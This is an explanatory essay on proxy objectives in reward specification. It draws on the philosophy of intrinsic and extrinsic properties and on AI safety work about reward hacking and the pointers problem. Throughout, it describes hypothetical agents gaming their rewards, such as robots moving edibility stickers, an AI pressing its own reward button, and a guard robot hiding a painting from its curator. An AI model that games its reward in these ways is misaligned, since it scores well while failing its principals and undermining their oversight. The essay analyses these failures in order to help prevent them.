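# Proxy objectives in reward specification: targets defined by extrinsic properties

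## Reward specifications, proxies, and intrinsic and extrinsic properties

A reward specification is the rule that scores an artificial agent's behaviour. Designers write the rule, or train a program to supply it, so that high scores go with the outcomes they want. Those outcomes are the *true objective*, whether or not anyone has put them into words. Very often the rule instead scores a *proxy*, something that correlates with the true objective in the circumstances the designers had in mind but may not in others. One common way to end up with a proxy is to define the target by facts outside it, such as a label somebody gave it or the place where it usually appears.

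The running example in what follows is a fruit seller who wants a robot to deliver edible fruit to customers. The robot cannot taste, so its designers need a rule it can apply, and the easiest rules to come up with (deliver what is red, deliver what the inspector has passed) do not refer to edibility itself. The choice of rule matters because designers test a specification in some circumstances and use it in others. The robot's own actions create some of these later circumstances, since if it can carry fruit, it can also move labels.

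### Reward functions, returns and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores by trial and error. At each step, the agent's surroundings are in some state, the agent takes an action, and a new state follows, which may depend partly on chance. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state-action pair. For the fruit robot, the true reward function could be 1 for handing a customer an edible fruit, −1 for handing over an inedible one, and 0 for everything else. A *policy* specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state.

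Training looks for a policy with a high *return*, which is the reward that the policy can expect to collect over time, with later rewards counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as a weighted sum of the rewards at successive steps:

$$\text{return of } \pi = (1-\gamma)\left(\bar{r}_0 + \gamma\,\bar{r}_1 + \gamma^{2}\,\bar{r}_2 + \cdots\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\bar{r}_t$ is the reward that the reward function $R$ gives at step $t$, averaged over everything that may happen when the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. The factor in front only sets the scale, so that a policy with a reward of 1 at every step has a return of 1.

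The return can also be written as the average of $R$ over the states and actions that the policy visits, weighted by how often and how soon it visits them. This form is more useful for understanding proxies because it shows that a policy's return depends on the reward function only at those states and actions. Two reward functions that agree on all of them give the policy the same return, however much they disagree elsewhere, so nobody watching the scores could tell which one was in use. A different policy visits different states and actions, where the two reward functions may disagree.

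### Written and learned specifications

Some reward functions are written by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. They define the true reward as the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, and note that a designer might well choose average speed instead. That choice is reasonable because higher speeds go with shorter commutes as long as people drive as they typically do. Writing a reward by hand is harder when the designer wants many things at once. The reward for a self-driving car would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law, and some of these cannot be measured at all.

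Other reward specifications are learned. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe an experiment in which human labellers repeatedly compared two videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of these judgements. In such systems, the scores used as reward come from a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements.

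Learning a reward spares the designer a formula, but a gap can remain. Labellers judge some sample of behaviour, and there is good reason to trust the model only on behaviour like that sample. The judgements may also be noisy or inconsistent, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. That paper treats hand-crafted and learned rewards alike as approximations to a true reward that the learner cannot consult, and it measures the shortfall at a given state and action by a simple subtraction:

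$$\Delta(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) - R^{*}(s,a)$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the proxy reward and $R^{*}$ the true one. If the fruit robot earns 1 for delivering a red apple that is rotten inside, and the true reward for that delivery is −1, the gap is 2.

Rudner and Toner distinguish three specifications, which can differ from one another. The *ideal specification* is a full description of what the designer wants, for example that a robot should move a mug from one place to another promptly, without breaking the mug or anything else. The *design specification* is what goes into the system, such as a formula that rewards keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The *revealed specification* is what the system then does in the world. In these terms, the true objective is the ideal specification, and a proxy is a design specification that stands in for it imperfectly.

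How much a proxy leaves out poorly predicts how much harm it does. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, imagine a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the omission is harmless in the sense that the robot never scores higher by doing something the owner likes less. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, even though the owner values them at 1 and 2, so the proxy ranks the two options in the wrong order. Formal definitions of reward hacking, which is scoring well on a proxy while doing badly on the true objective, build on reversals like this one. Even the attic-only reward would be harmless if the robot could only clean the whole house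 or none of it, but it fails when the robot has to choose between rooms.

That last condition is a *circumstance*, a fact outside the target that can change while the target stays the same. A proxy's *link* is the regularity that makes it agree with the true objective, though only in some circumstances. In the traffic simulator, the link is that fast traffic means short commutes, and the circumstance is that people drive in the usual way.

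### The duplicate test

Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it on its own account, and extrinsic if the thing has it because of how it relates to the rest of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) illustrates the difference with mass and weight. A brass block moved from Earth to the Moon keeps its mass but weighs about a sixth as much.

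In *Extrinsic properties*, the philosopher David Lewis (1999) distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic properties by comparing perfect duplicates. Duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, but those in different surroundings will differ in their extrinsic properties. Lewis counts shape, charge and internal structure as intrinsic. He counts being a brother, being in debt and being within three miles of the Carfax crossroads in Oxford as at least partly extrinsic.

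Being marked edible by an inspector is an extrinsic property of an apple. A perfect duplicate of the apple and its sticker would lack that property, because no inspector would have put the sticker there. A case from Rudner and Toner has the same form. Amazon developed a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired. Being hired by Amazon is a different property from being a strong candidate, and it is extrinsic, because another recruiter might have rejected a duplicate of a successful applicant. The tool learned to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

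A thing can gain or lose extrinsic properties without itself changing. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, though nothing need have happened to her at that moment. Philosophers call this a "mere Cambridge change". An apple undergoes one when the inspector withdraws its certificate. But if the cold store breaks down and the apple rots, the apple itself has changed, even though the cause was external. The duplicate test checks whether a property consists in relations to other things, and an outside cause does not by itself make a property extrinsic.

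The test is usable, but it is not a definition. Lewis admits that it is circular, because perfect duplicates are things with the same intrinsic properties, so anyone applying the test must already have some idea of what "intrinsic" means. An early attempt to avoid the circularity proposed that a property is intrinsic if a thing could have it while being alone in the universe. But being alone is itself a property that a lone thing can have, and it depends on what else exists. Rae Langton and David Lewis therefore required that four cases be possible: a lone thing with the property, a lone thing without it, an accompanied thing with it and an accompanied thing without it.

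Langton and Lewis saw that the four conditions still let in some extrinsic properties. The property of being *either a lone cube or an accompanied non-cube* meets all four, yet whether a cube has it depends entirely on whether the cube is accompanied. They responded by excluding such either-or properties at the first stage and building the definition from the rest. Dan Marshall and Josh Parsons later argued that, given common views about what is possible, no definition in purely logical terms (possibility, parthood, set membership and the like) can succeed.

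Philosophers may not all mean the same thing by "intrinsic". Being Barack Obama seems to be a matter of how Obama himself is, but a perfect duplicate of him would be a different person, so the property fails the duplicate test. Little of this affects reward specifications, because most philosophical uses of the distinction do not depend on its exact analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The exception is the either-or property, which appears below in an example of a bad rule for delivering fruit.

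### Intrinsic, essential and terminal

Figdor observes in *Intrinsically/Extrinsically* that people use "intrinsically" and "essentially" almost interchangeably in everyday talk. Talk of goals adds to the confusion, because wanting a thing "for its intrinsic value" commonly means wanting it for its own sake. There are three separate distinctions here: intrinsic or extrinsic, essential or accidental, and wanted for its own sake or as a means to something else.

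On the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* calls modal, a thing's essential properties are those it could not exist without, and its accidental properties are those it has but could have lacked. An intrinsic property can be accidental. Sider's *Intrinsic Properties* (1996) classes having long hair as intrinsic, unlike having a long-haired brother, and a person can lose long hair and still exist. An essential property can also be extrinsic, if Saul Kripke was right that nobody could have come from a completely different egg and sperm. His claim is controversial, but it would make a person's origin essential, and that origin is extrinsic because a duplicate assembled in a laboratory would lack it.

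A terminal goal is one that somebody has for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that somebody has for what it leads to. Either kind of goal can concern intrinsic or extrinsic properties. A laboratory may want a metal block for its mass, an intrinsic property, but only to check a set of scales. A widower may treasure a ring for its own sake because his wife wore it, and having been worn by her is an extrinsic property of the ring.

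*A Distinction in Value* (1999) reports that moral philosophers traditionally saw no difference between these two distinctions. Korsgaard (2012) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* for keeping them separate, and her advice is sound for reward specifications. Without that separation, someone who learns that a target is extrinsic may conclude that it is only a means to something else, or only a stand-in for it. The ring example shows that neither conclusion follows.

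Whether a property is essential also does not determine whether someone values it terminally. On Kripke and Hilary Putnam's view, water essentially consists of H₂O molecules, but a gardener who wants something with that composition wants it for the sake of the plants. A person may want a sick friend to be free of pain for the friend's own sake, even though freedom from pain is an accidental property.

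### Four substitutes for "edible"

Edibility can serve as the robot's true target only once we specify who is eating, since eucalyptus leaves feed koalas but poison people. If the eater is an ordinary human customer, edibility depends only on the fruit's own make-up, so a perfect duplicate of an edible apple is also edible. Edibility is also an accidental property, since the same apple can lose it by rotting.

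The designers might put any of the following in its place.

| The robot delivers fruit that is… | Must a perfect duplicate qualify too? | Circumstance the rule relies on |
|---|---|---|
| red | Yes | In the present stock, the red fruit is the edible fruit |
| marked edible by the inspector | No | The inspector judges correctly, and nobody else applies or moves the marks |
| in the place from which fruit usually reaches customers | No | Only edible fruit gets there, and somebody still takes it on to customers |
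| edible if it is before noon, otherwise inedible | No | It is before noon |

Redness is an intrinsic property, at least on the usual view, which Peter Vallentyne's *Intrinsic Properties Defined* shares. A rule that gives a robot one point for each red fruit it delivers is still a proxy, because the link between being red and being edible lies outside the fruit. Suppose a crate holds eight ripe red apples and two inedible, unripe green ones. A robot that delivers all the red fruit and nothing else scores 8 under both the proxy and the true reward, leaving discounting aside. The next crate holds five good green pears and five red apples, three of them rotten inside. The same policy, with the same meaning of "red", now scores 5 under the proxy but 2 − 3 = −1 under the true reward, which subtracts a point for each rotten apple.

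The robot's own actions can break the link between edibility and the inspector's mark or the usual place. If the robot earns reward for each marked fruit it delivers, moving a sticker from a good apple to a bad one earns as much reward as finding another good apple. If it earns reward for fruit in the dispatch bay, it can carry rotten fruit there. Neither action makes any fruit more edible. A rule that names an intrinsic property is not necessarily safe either, since a robot with access to dye could make fruit red.

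The noon rule has the same structure as the property of being either a lone cube or an accompanied non-cube. It picks out edible fruit before noon and inedible fruit after noon, so it accepts one of two identical apples and rejects the other if one is tested at eleven o'clock and the other at one. An occasional bad apple might expose the red rule in testing. But the noon rule matches the true objective on every fruit in every morning trial, so testing would need to include at least one afternoon trial to expose it.

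## Naming a target and tracking it by a contingent sign

Delivering the red fruit was the same as delivering the edible fruit with one crate but not with the next. Philosophers of language have studied a similar case, in which two expressions pick out the same thing but only one of them would still pick it out if circumstances were different. Their vocabulary helps explain what makes something a proxy.

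### Names and descriptions

"Richard Nixon" and "the US President in 1970" pick out the same man. But Hubert Humphrey might have beaten Nixon in the 1968 election, and then the President in 1970 would have been Humphrey, while Nixon would still have been Nixon. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, calls an expression a *rigid designator* if it designates the same object in every possible world (every way that everything might have gone) where that object exists. "Richard Nixon" is rigid, and "the US President in 1970" is not.

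When we use our word "Nixon" to talk about a situation in which he has a different name, we still pick out Nixon. We do not need a list of features to recognise him there, because we stipulate that we are talking about him and ask what might have happened to him. Kripke objects to the picture of possible worlds as distant countries seen through a telescope, in which an observer has to work out which inhabitant is Nixon. Similarly, a designer does not need to define what makes this apple the one it is before asking what would follow if somebody moved its sticker.

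The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* notes that "Hesperus" is a name for Venus, and that "the brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon" usually picks out Venus too. If cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, the description might have picked out Mars. What the description picks out can also change over time, since a passing comet may be brighter than Venus on some nights.

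"The successor of 2" picks out 3 in every possible world, because arithmetic could not have been otherwise. Links that people discovered by experiment can also be necessary. Pure gold contains only the element with atomic number 79, and *Naming and Necessity* treats this as a necessary truth, so that nothing could be pure gold without meeting the condition or meet it without being pure gold. A robot that collected only objects made of that element would therefore collect only pure gold, while one that collected shiny yellow lumps would also bring back fool's gold.

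### Fixing a reference and giving a meaning

A description that refers to different things in different possible worlds can still be used to introduce a term that refers to the same thing in all of them. Suppose somebody stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain time. Kripke points out that this person can still say the stick would not have been a metre long if somebody had heated it at that time. The stipulation *fixes the reference* of "one metre" by using the stick to single out a length, which the term then stands for in every possible world. It does not *give the meaning* of the term. If "one metre" meant "the length of that stick, whatever it is", the heated stick would still have been a metre long by definition.

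People first identified heat by a sign, the sensation it causes, but heat could exist on a planet where nobody feels it. Creatures with different nerves might also get the same sensation from light. According to *Naming and Necessity*, the light would then feel like heat without being heat. People used the sensation to pick out a phenomenon, which they later discovered is molecular motion. Once they knew that, they could tell when the sensation misleads.

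The speaker's instruction for applying a term to new situations determines whether it keeps referring to the same individual or refers to whoever fits a description in each situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who introduces the name "Joy" for the most joy-filled individual there is. The name then refers to that individual even in situations where he or she is glum. Another speaker points at an old painting and uses "Originalowner" to refer, in any possible world, to whoever first owned the painting in that world. This term's reference changes from world to world, even though the speaker introduced it by pointing at a particular object.

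The designers of the fruit seller's specification can use the inspector's sticker in two ways. They might use it to fix a reference, so that "sound" refers to the condition that the fruit with these stickers is now in. If a robot then moves a sticker onto a rotten apple, the apple is mislabelled. Or they might define a sound apple as any apple with a sticker, in which case moving the sticker turns the rotten apple into a sound one.

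### Direct and proxy queries

A similar distinction applies to goals. Imagine an organism called Fred whose only goal is to find food, and who lives where all the food is red and nothing else is. He could ask of each thing "Is this food?", which is a *direct query* because a true answer tells him whether the thing satisfies his goal. Or he could ask "Is this red?", which is a *proxy query* because the answer helps him only because of what happens to be red in his surroundings.

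One standard theory of meaning makes the comparison exact. It treats a statement as a division of possible worlds into those where the statement is true and those where it is false. It treats a question as a division of possible worlds into cells, one for each complete answer, with every world in exactly one cell. For a single object that Fred comes across, four kinds of world matter:

| | Red | Not red |
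|---|---|---|
| Food | A | B |
| Not food | C | D |

"Is this food?" divides the table by rows, with A and B in one cell and C and D in the other, while "Is this red?" divides it by columns. Differences between worlds in the same cell don't affect the answer, so colour is irrelevant to "Is this food?". With ten objects, "Which of these are food?" has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. Learning that the third object is not food rules out half of them, and a complete answer leaves only one.

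Only A and D occur where Fred lives, and both questions separate A from D, so nobody watching him there could tell from his choices which question he was asking.

The direct query, "Is this food?", fits Fred's goal in every world where he has that goal, while the proxy query stops fitting it in a world where food is blue. This difference is not one between rigid and non-rigid words, since many philosophers count "red" as rigid because it stands for the same colour in every world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The red query fails in the blue-food world because "red" keeps its reference while the food changes colour. Fred would do better there with a non-rigid phrase. "Is this the colour that food has here?" leads him to red things at home and to blue things in the other world. A query should therefore be judged by whether its answers match the answers to "Is this food?"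 as circumstances change, and the rigidity of its words does not settle that.

A division into cells also leaves out part of a goal. "Is this food?" and "Is this inedible?" divide things into the same two cells. A bird that collects inedible pebbles for its nest needs to draw the same distinction as Fred, but acts on the opposite answer. An observer who knows which questions an agent asks knows which differences matter to it, but still has to find out which answer it is looking for.

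### Turning the food blue

An observer can test whether Fred is following food or redness by breaking the link between them. Suppose the observer colours the food with a harmless blue dye and scatters some red pebbles. If Fred goes to the food, redness was not guiding him, and if he goes to the pebbles, it probably was. This method is called *counterfactual variation*, changing a circumstance while holding the supposed target fixed to see what an agent follows. The dye has to be harmless because a poisonous dye would change what is food as well as what is red. If Fred then stayed away, the observer would not know which change had put him off.

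Fred may go to the pebbles because he wants red things for their own sake, or because he wants food and treats redness as evidence of it, as people judge milk by its smell. His first choice would be the same either way, but his later choices would differ. If he wants food and can learn, he will give up on red things after biting a few pebbles, whereas if he wants red things, he will carry on. If he carries on until he starves, his death shows that he needed food, but not that he was looking for it.

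A single situation in which Fred passes over food for something else can refute the claim that he asks directly about food, provided he could recognise and reach the food. But no finite number of successes can confirm the claim, because other rules fit the same successes. If Fred finds the blue food, for example, he may be following a sweet smell. If the observer masks the smell, Fred may be going by texture instead.

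Suppose objects differ in 20 yes-or-no features, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of object, and a rule accepts or rejects each kind. Each new kind that the observer tests eliminates half of the remaining rules. After 1,000 such tests in which Fred chose correctly, the number of rules that still fit everything he did is 2 to the power of 1,047,576. Only one of those rules accepts exactly the kinds that are food.

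Testing is still worthwhile, because hardly any of those rules are plausible. If the observer has good reason to think that Fred goes by colour, smell or food value, two well-chosen tests can show which it is. The conclusion then depends on both the tests and the observer's initial short list. A cautious observer keeps every candidate that fits Fred's behaviour until a test rules it out.

Researchers test language models with exams written for people, such as the Advanced Placement exams that American school students take. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that these exams are valid tests of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. Without that assumption, correct answers may show only "potemkin understanding", an illusion of understanding. The argument does not establish how often this illusion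 occurs, but it identifies the assumption that allows a finite test to support a general conclusion.

### Why a proxy need not be extrinsic

Fred's case does not fit the idea that true targets are intrinsic and proxies extrinsic. Being nutritious for Fred is extrinsic, because a leaf would lose that property if he lost an enzyme overnight. (The fruit seller's target was intrinsic only because we had fixed the eater.)

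Redness, on the other hand, is usually considered intrinsic. Some philosophers take a colour to be a tendency to produce certain visual impressions, which seems to make it depend on observers. *Naming and Necessity* rejects this view in a note, using yellow as its example. On its account, the impressions fix the reference of "yellow", but the word stands for a property of the objects themselves, which the objects would keep if everybody were blind. If the same is true of red, Fred's proxy is intrinsic and his target is extrinsic.

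What makes redness a proxy for food is that the two agree only contingently. Let $T(x,w)$ be 1 if object $x$ meets the true objective in world $w$, and 0 if it does not. Let $P(x,w)$ record in the same way whether $x$ has the substitute property. Then $P$ is a proxy for $T$, with a link that holds in the set of worlds $C$, if

$$P(x,w)=T(x,w)\ \text{for every } x \text{ and every } w \in C,$$

$$P(x,w)\neq T(x,w)\ \text{for some } x \text{ and some } w \notin C.$$

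This is an idealisation, because most proxies make some mistakes even in favourable circumstances.

The duplicate test still shows that if one property is intrinsic and another is extrinsic, something could have one without the other. Two perfect duplicates can differ in the extrinsic property but not in the intrinsic one, and when they do, one of them has only one of the two properties. The inspector's mark therefore cannot match edibility in every possible case, and redness cannot always match being nutritious for Fred. But two intrinsic properties can also fail to match, as redness and edibility did in the rotten red apples.

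The argument proves that a disagreement is possible, which may not worry an engineer. A greengrocer's spring scales respond to weight, yet they rank apples correctly by mass and will do so for as long as the shop stays on Earth. The practical question is whether the system could encounter or create circumstances in which the link between the sign and the target fails. Also, not every extrinsic property in a specification stands in for something else, as we saw with the widower's ring.

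### Labelled examples as pointers

Designers who cannot define a target can point to instances of it. *Naming and Necessity* describes a hypothetical case in which people introduce the word "gold" this way, for the substance in almost all the items of a sample. The words "almost all" allow for some fool's gold, which people can throw out once they know what the other items are made of. If the sample turns out to be a thorough mixture, they may decide that there are two kinds of gold, or they may stop using the word.

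Labelled examples define a target in a similar way, as whatever the positive examples have in common. Gold is an easier case than most because its samples share a chemical nature that scientists can discover, whereas positive examples of a helpful answer may share no such nature. Any set of positive examples also has other things in common, including the fact that somebody labelled them positive.

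Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), describes an AI meant to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. The designers intend each press to mark an example of the goal. Each press results from a chain of events: a farm grows a strawberry, somebody carries it to the pedestal, and the second person sees it, judges it to be a strawberry and presses the button. The designers mean the strawberry, but the AI could also separate the examples by whether the object came from a strawberry farm, makes the second person think of a strawberry, or leads to a button press.

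The later links in this chain predict the labels better than the strawberry does. Yudkowsky imagines that the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button when there is a scarf on the pedestal. Suppose that 10 labels out of 1,000 are accidents like this. The concept "strawberry on the pedestal" then predicts 990 correctly, and "whatever leads to a press of the button" predicts all 1,000. People who had fixed a reference with the same sample would set the ten accidents aside, as they do with fool's gold, but an objective that rewards only accuracy on the labels favours the concept that includes them.

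This is the same difference as the one between "Joy" and "Originalowner". The labels can pick out a kind of object, which remains the target even when the labels are wrong, or the target can be whatever gets a positive label in each new situation. In the second case, a convincing plastic strawberry meets the goal, and so does a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

Experiments by the AI itself make matters worse. Suppose it presses the button with no strawberry in the room to find out whether the goal concerns strawberries or button presses. The result counts as a positive example, which wrongly supports the button-press hypothesis. Counterfactual variation worked with Fred because the observer knew what was food without asking Fred, whereas the AI learns the result through the button it has just pressed.

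Yudkowsky considers several remedies. The AI could stay close to the training cases, for instance by fetching the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. It could describe the rival goals to the designers and ask which one they meant before trying any of them. Or the learning method could rule out concepts that depend on the labeller or the button. This last remedy may fail if the AI's idea of a strawberry's properties becomes so complicated that it amounts to a model of what fools the labeller. Yudkowsky does not think the problem is hopeless. His argument concerns the limit where a system understands the whole chain and accuracy on the labels alone determines which concept it learns. A method that also penalised complicated concepts could settle on strawberries and accept the ten errors.

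### The pointers problem

Pointing at strawberries is fairly easy because people can usually see whether they have one. Much of what people value is harder to check. John Wentworth names this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he claims that human values concern *latent variables*, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person infers rather than observes. Examples are whether a smiling person is happy and how life is going for someone they will never meet.

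Wentworth uses an idealised agent to stand for a person. The agent has a model $M$ of causes and effects among variables $X$, most of which it cannot observe, and it chooses the action $a$ that makes

$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[u(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(a)\big]$$

as large as possible. Here $u$ is the utility function, which measures how good things are by the agent's own standards, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent brings $a$ about. The agent acts on an average taken over its own model, but what it cares about is $u(X)$, which depends on how things really are. A parent wants a missing child to be safe, and a false report that the child is safe would raise the parent's estimate without giving the parent what he or she wants.

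An AI that learns from people's judgements is learning from their estimates of what is happening. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows somebody pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. A genocide is taking place in one of these worlds, but the pictures do not show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. When mass graves do appear, usually in pictures of news broadcasts, the person ranks the world low. The AI could conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. The proxy is then "no atrocity in the pictures", which tracks the true objective only as long as people get to see the atrocities that happen.

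The difficulty remains if the person ranks the AI's possible actions instead of pictures, because they then have to predict what each action would lead to, and may lack the time, the knowledge or even the concepts to do it. For example, a premodern thinker could hardly have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering. Watching what people do is not enough either, because people care about things that their choices never affect.

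Another question is what the variables in a person's model correspond to in the world. Wentworth's example is somebody who wants ghosts to be happy. The person wants real happiness for real ghosts, but there are none. A variable such as "tree" is more promising, because trees form a pattern that helps to predict things, and even an alien with a very different model might notice it. Wentworth has since developed this idea in work on "natural latents". *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by somebody studying that work, finds big gaps in the existing literature and finds both its examples and their connection to the mathematics unsatisfying.

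Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) distinguishes several difficulties that are easily confused. One is that many different utility functions fit the same human behaviour. Another is that even somebody who knew a person's values exactly might be unable to express them in terms of the AI's model. Demski's example of the second is depression, which people speak of as a single hidden condition but many psychologists think is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI with a detailed model of those problems might have no variable for depression, but it should not respond by trying to convince people that their depression is cured.

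Demski proposes that in such cases people should have good reason to believe that the AI's estimate tracks the real state of what they care about, even if it differs from their own estimate. People already trust some experts in this way. A patient may think that a distinguished psychiatrist can judge her depression better than she can. This standard rightly ties the AI's estimate to the condition itself, but people still have to judge whether the estimate tracks the condition, and they can be wrong about that too.

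### Pointers that can resolve in several ways

A pointer that works today may become ambiguous as a system learns more. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* illustrates this with an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A helpful person from today might explain that the altruist's real concern is something like an animal's capacity to suffer, or might just answer yes or no to the question "soul" seems to stand for. Either way, somebody has to decide what the old word should refer to once better concepts are available.

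The same essay applies this to a proposal for controlling an AI in which researchers would find the AI's internal concept of the intended goal and the process it uses to search for plans, then direct the search at that concept. But training makes a concept only as precise as the training task requires. The AI might behave well for a while and then learn finer distinctions, after which its old concept could develop in several directions. Demski describes a similar choice for people who have built their morality around the happiness of ancestral ghosts and then learn that there are no ghosts. They could keep their rules and drop the explanation, drop every value they had explained by ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. Their earlier use of the word "ghost" doesn't determine which of these is right.

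*The Pointer Resolution Problem* suggests training the AI on the intended goal throughout, so that its concept of the goal improves along with its other abilities. This requires a good specification of the goal, and the essay warns that training on a weak proxy would be risky.

A reader commenting on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that language models make the difficulty much smaller. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing and become expert at inferring what people mean, so a designer can point to a concept by describing it in ordinary words. This works even for mistaken concepts, since a model trained on text about vampires has learned what people believe about them. The reader concedes that this way of pointing is easy to disturb, because other text in the input can change what the model does.

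The reply counts against the worry that an AI would have no concept close to the human one. It counts less against the worry about the strawberry, which was about the concept that training turns into the goal. A robot with a built-in language model might correctly explain what customers mean by "edible" and still earn its reward for delivering stickers.

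## Targets that really do depend on outside relations

Some people want a thing because of how it relates to something else. A museum that wants a painting by Picasso does not want a perfect copy, although the two differ only in their histories. A designer could not specify what the museum wants if an objective could mention only the intrinsic properties of its target. That restriction would stop a robot from earning reward by moving stickers, but it goes further than one of Yudkowsky's remedies for the strawberry problem, which was to rule out concepts that depend on the labeller or the button.

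### Two distinctions in goodness

Korsgaard distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic value by where a thing's value comes from, and ends from means by how people value the thing. The familiar contrast between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value takes one term from each distinction. If the two are kept separate, a thing can have *final value*, or value for its own sake, because of facts outside it.

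Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not accept a plastic parka instead, even if it kept them warmer, so they don't want the coat merely for warmth. Someone might list it with travel and peace of mind among the things he has always wanted. Yet nobody would care about coats if humans did not suffer from cold. Korsgaard concludes that people can value such things for their own sakes on the condition that the things are useful, and she says the same of handsome china and enamelled frying pans.

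Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, finds a gap in this scheme. Her character Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. The ring may also remind him of his wife, or make him uneasy if he sees it while flirting, but he does not value it only for these effects. He values it neither for its own sake nor simply as a means. Langton adds the option of valuing a thing *extrinsically*, for the sake of something else that need not be one of its effects. She might say that the widower also values his wife's ring extrinsically. A designer can leave open whether he does, because an identical ring from a jeweller would disappoint both men.

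### Pens, dresses and wildernesses

In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) argues that a thing's value for its own sake may depend partly on its relations to other things, and even on its usefulness. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that the world is still richer for having this pen, even though it is no longer used. An identical pen that Lincoln never used would not have this value.

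In *A Distinction in Value*, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a dress that people value because it belonged to Princess Diana, and a wilderness, borrowed from John O'Neill, that people value because no human has touched it. They argue that a wish to feel connected to Diana may explain how admirers came to value the dress, but it does not follow that they value it only as a means to that feeling. The wilderness example supports this argument, since people can value a wilderness they could never visit.

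The same paper distinguishes what a thing's value rests on from what confers the value. The legality of a chess move rests on the position on the board, but our conventions make such moves legal. Similarly, people's desires may make a painting valuable, while the features they desire it for belong to the painting and its history. This distinction matters when writing an objective. "Get the painting that the museum wants" mentions the museum's desire, so a robot could satisfy it by changing what the museum wants. "Get the painting that Picasso made" mentions only the feature the museum desires the painting for.

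Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the three examples fail by the standards of the philosophers who use them. On one common account, a thing has final value only if its value does not derive from the value of something else. But the pen is valuable because it was a useful instrument, and an instrument is valuable because of what it brings about. The dress's value similarly depends on Diana, since the dress would not have that value if she had been a villain. Tucker classes all three as cases of sentimental value, a capacity to stir the feelings of particular people, and concedes that the argument does not apply to the untouched wilderness.

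Others would not accept this classification. Fletcher's *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value* (2008) treats sentimental value as a kind of final value, because "final" in this debate means only "not instrumental". Tenen uses family heirlooms to question whether valuing something for its own sake has to be unconditional.

Tucker's argument concerns impartial value, the value a thing has from the point of view of the universe. A designer needs to know only what the *principal* (the person or organisation the system is supposed to serve) wants, even if the reason for wanting it is sentimental. The villain case also shows that a target can depend on more than the relation the principal mentions. A collector who asks for a dress that Diana owned may want it partly because of how she lived.

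### Does the value belong to the thing or to a state of affairs?

Some philosophers accept that these relations matter but deny that the value belongs to the thing. They assign it instead to a state of affairs, *that a wilderness untouched by humans exists*. Being untouched is a relation between the wilderness and people outside it, but that relation is internal to the state of affairs, so the value is intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains that W. D. Ross would place the frying pan's intrinsic value in a fact, such as that the pan plays a certain role in our lives. The pan itself would have only extrinsic value, through its relation to that fact.

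According to one argument, if being valuable means being worth preferring or promoting, then only states of affairs can be valuable. Somebody who prefers an apple to an orange, for example, really prefers having or eating the apple, which is a state of affairs. This view also makes values easier to add up, because everything valuable is the same kind of thing.

*A Distinction in Value* objects that this gets the explanation backwards, because the existence of the wilderness is valuable only if the wilderness itself is valuable. It is also hard to say whether the valuable state of affairs is that the dress exists, that it continues to exist, or that nobody wilfully destroys it. Someone could think the dress is worth preserving without thinking that the world is better for containing it. People also respond to value in ways other than promoting it, such as cherishing or protecting a thing.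 The paper quotes Marcia Baron, who holds that we should produce as much as possible of some values but should avoid violating others.

Both views include the relation in what has value, so neither supports describing the museum's target by its pigments and brushstrokes alone. They differ in what they lead a designer to consider first. A reward function scores states and actions, which fits the state-of-affairs view, but the designer still has to choose the right state. Suppose a robot guards the museum's Picasso. If it earns a point for each original painting in the building, it has a reason to acquire more. If it earns a point for each day that this painting survives, it will carry the painting out of a fire, but it may also hide it from a curator who wants to lend it to a risky exhibition. If it loses points only when it damages the painting, it can let the painting burn without penalty.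 To choose among these rewards, the designer has to ask how the museum wants the robot to treat the painting, and the view that assigns the value to the painting puts that question first.

### A painting, a patient and a father

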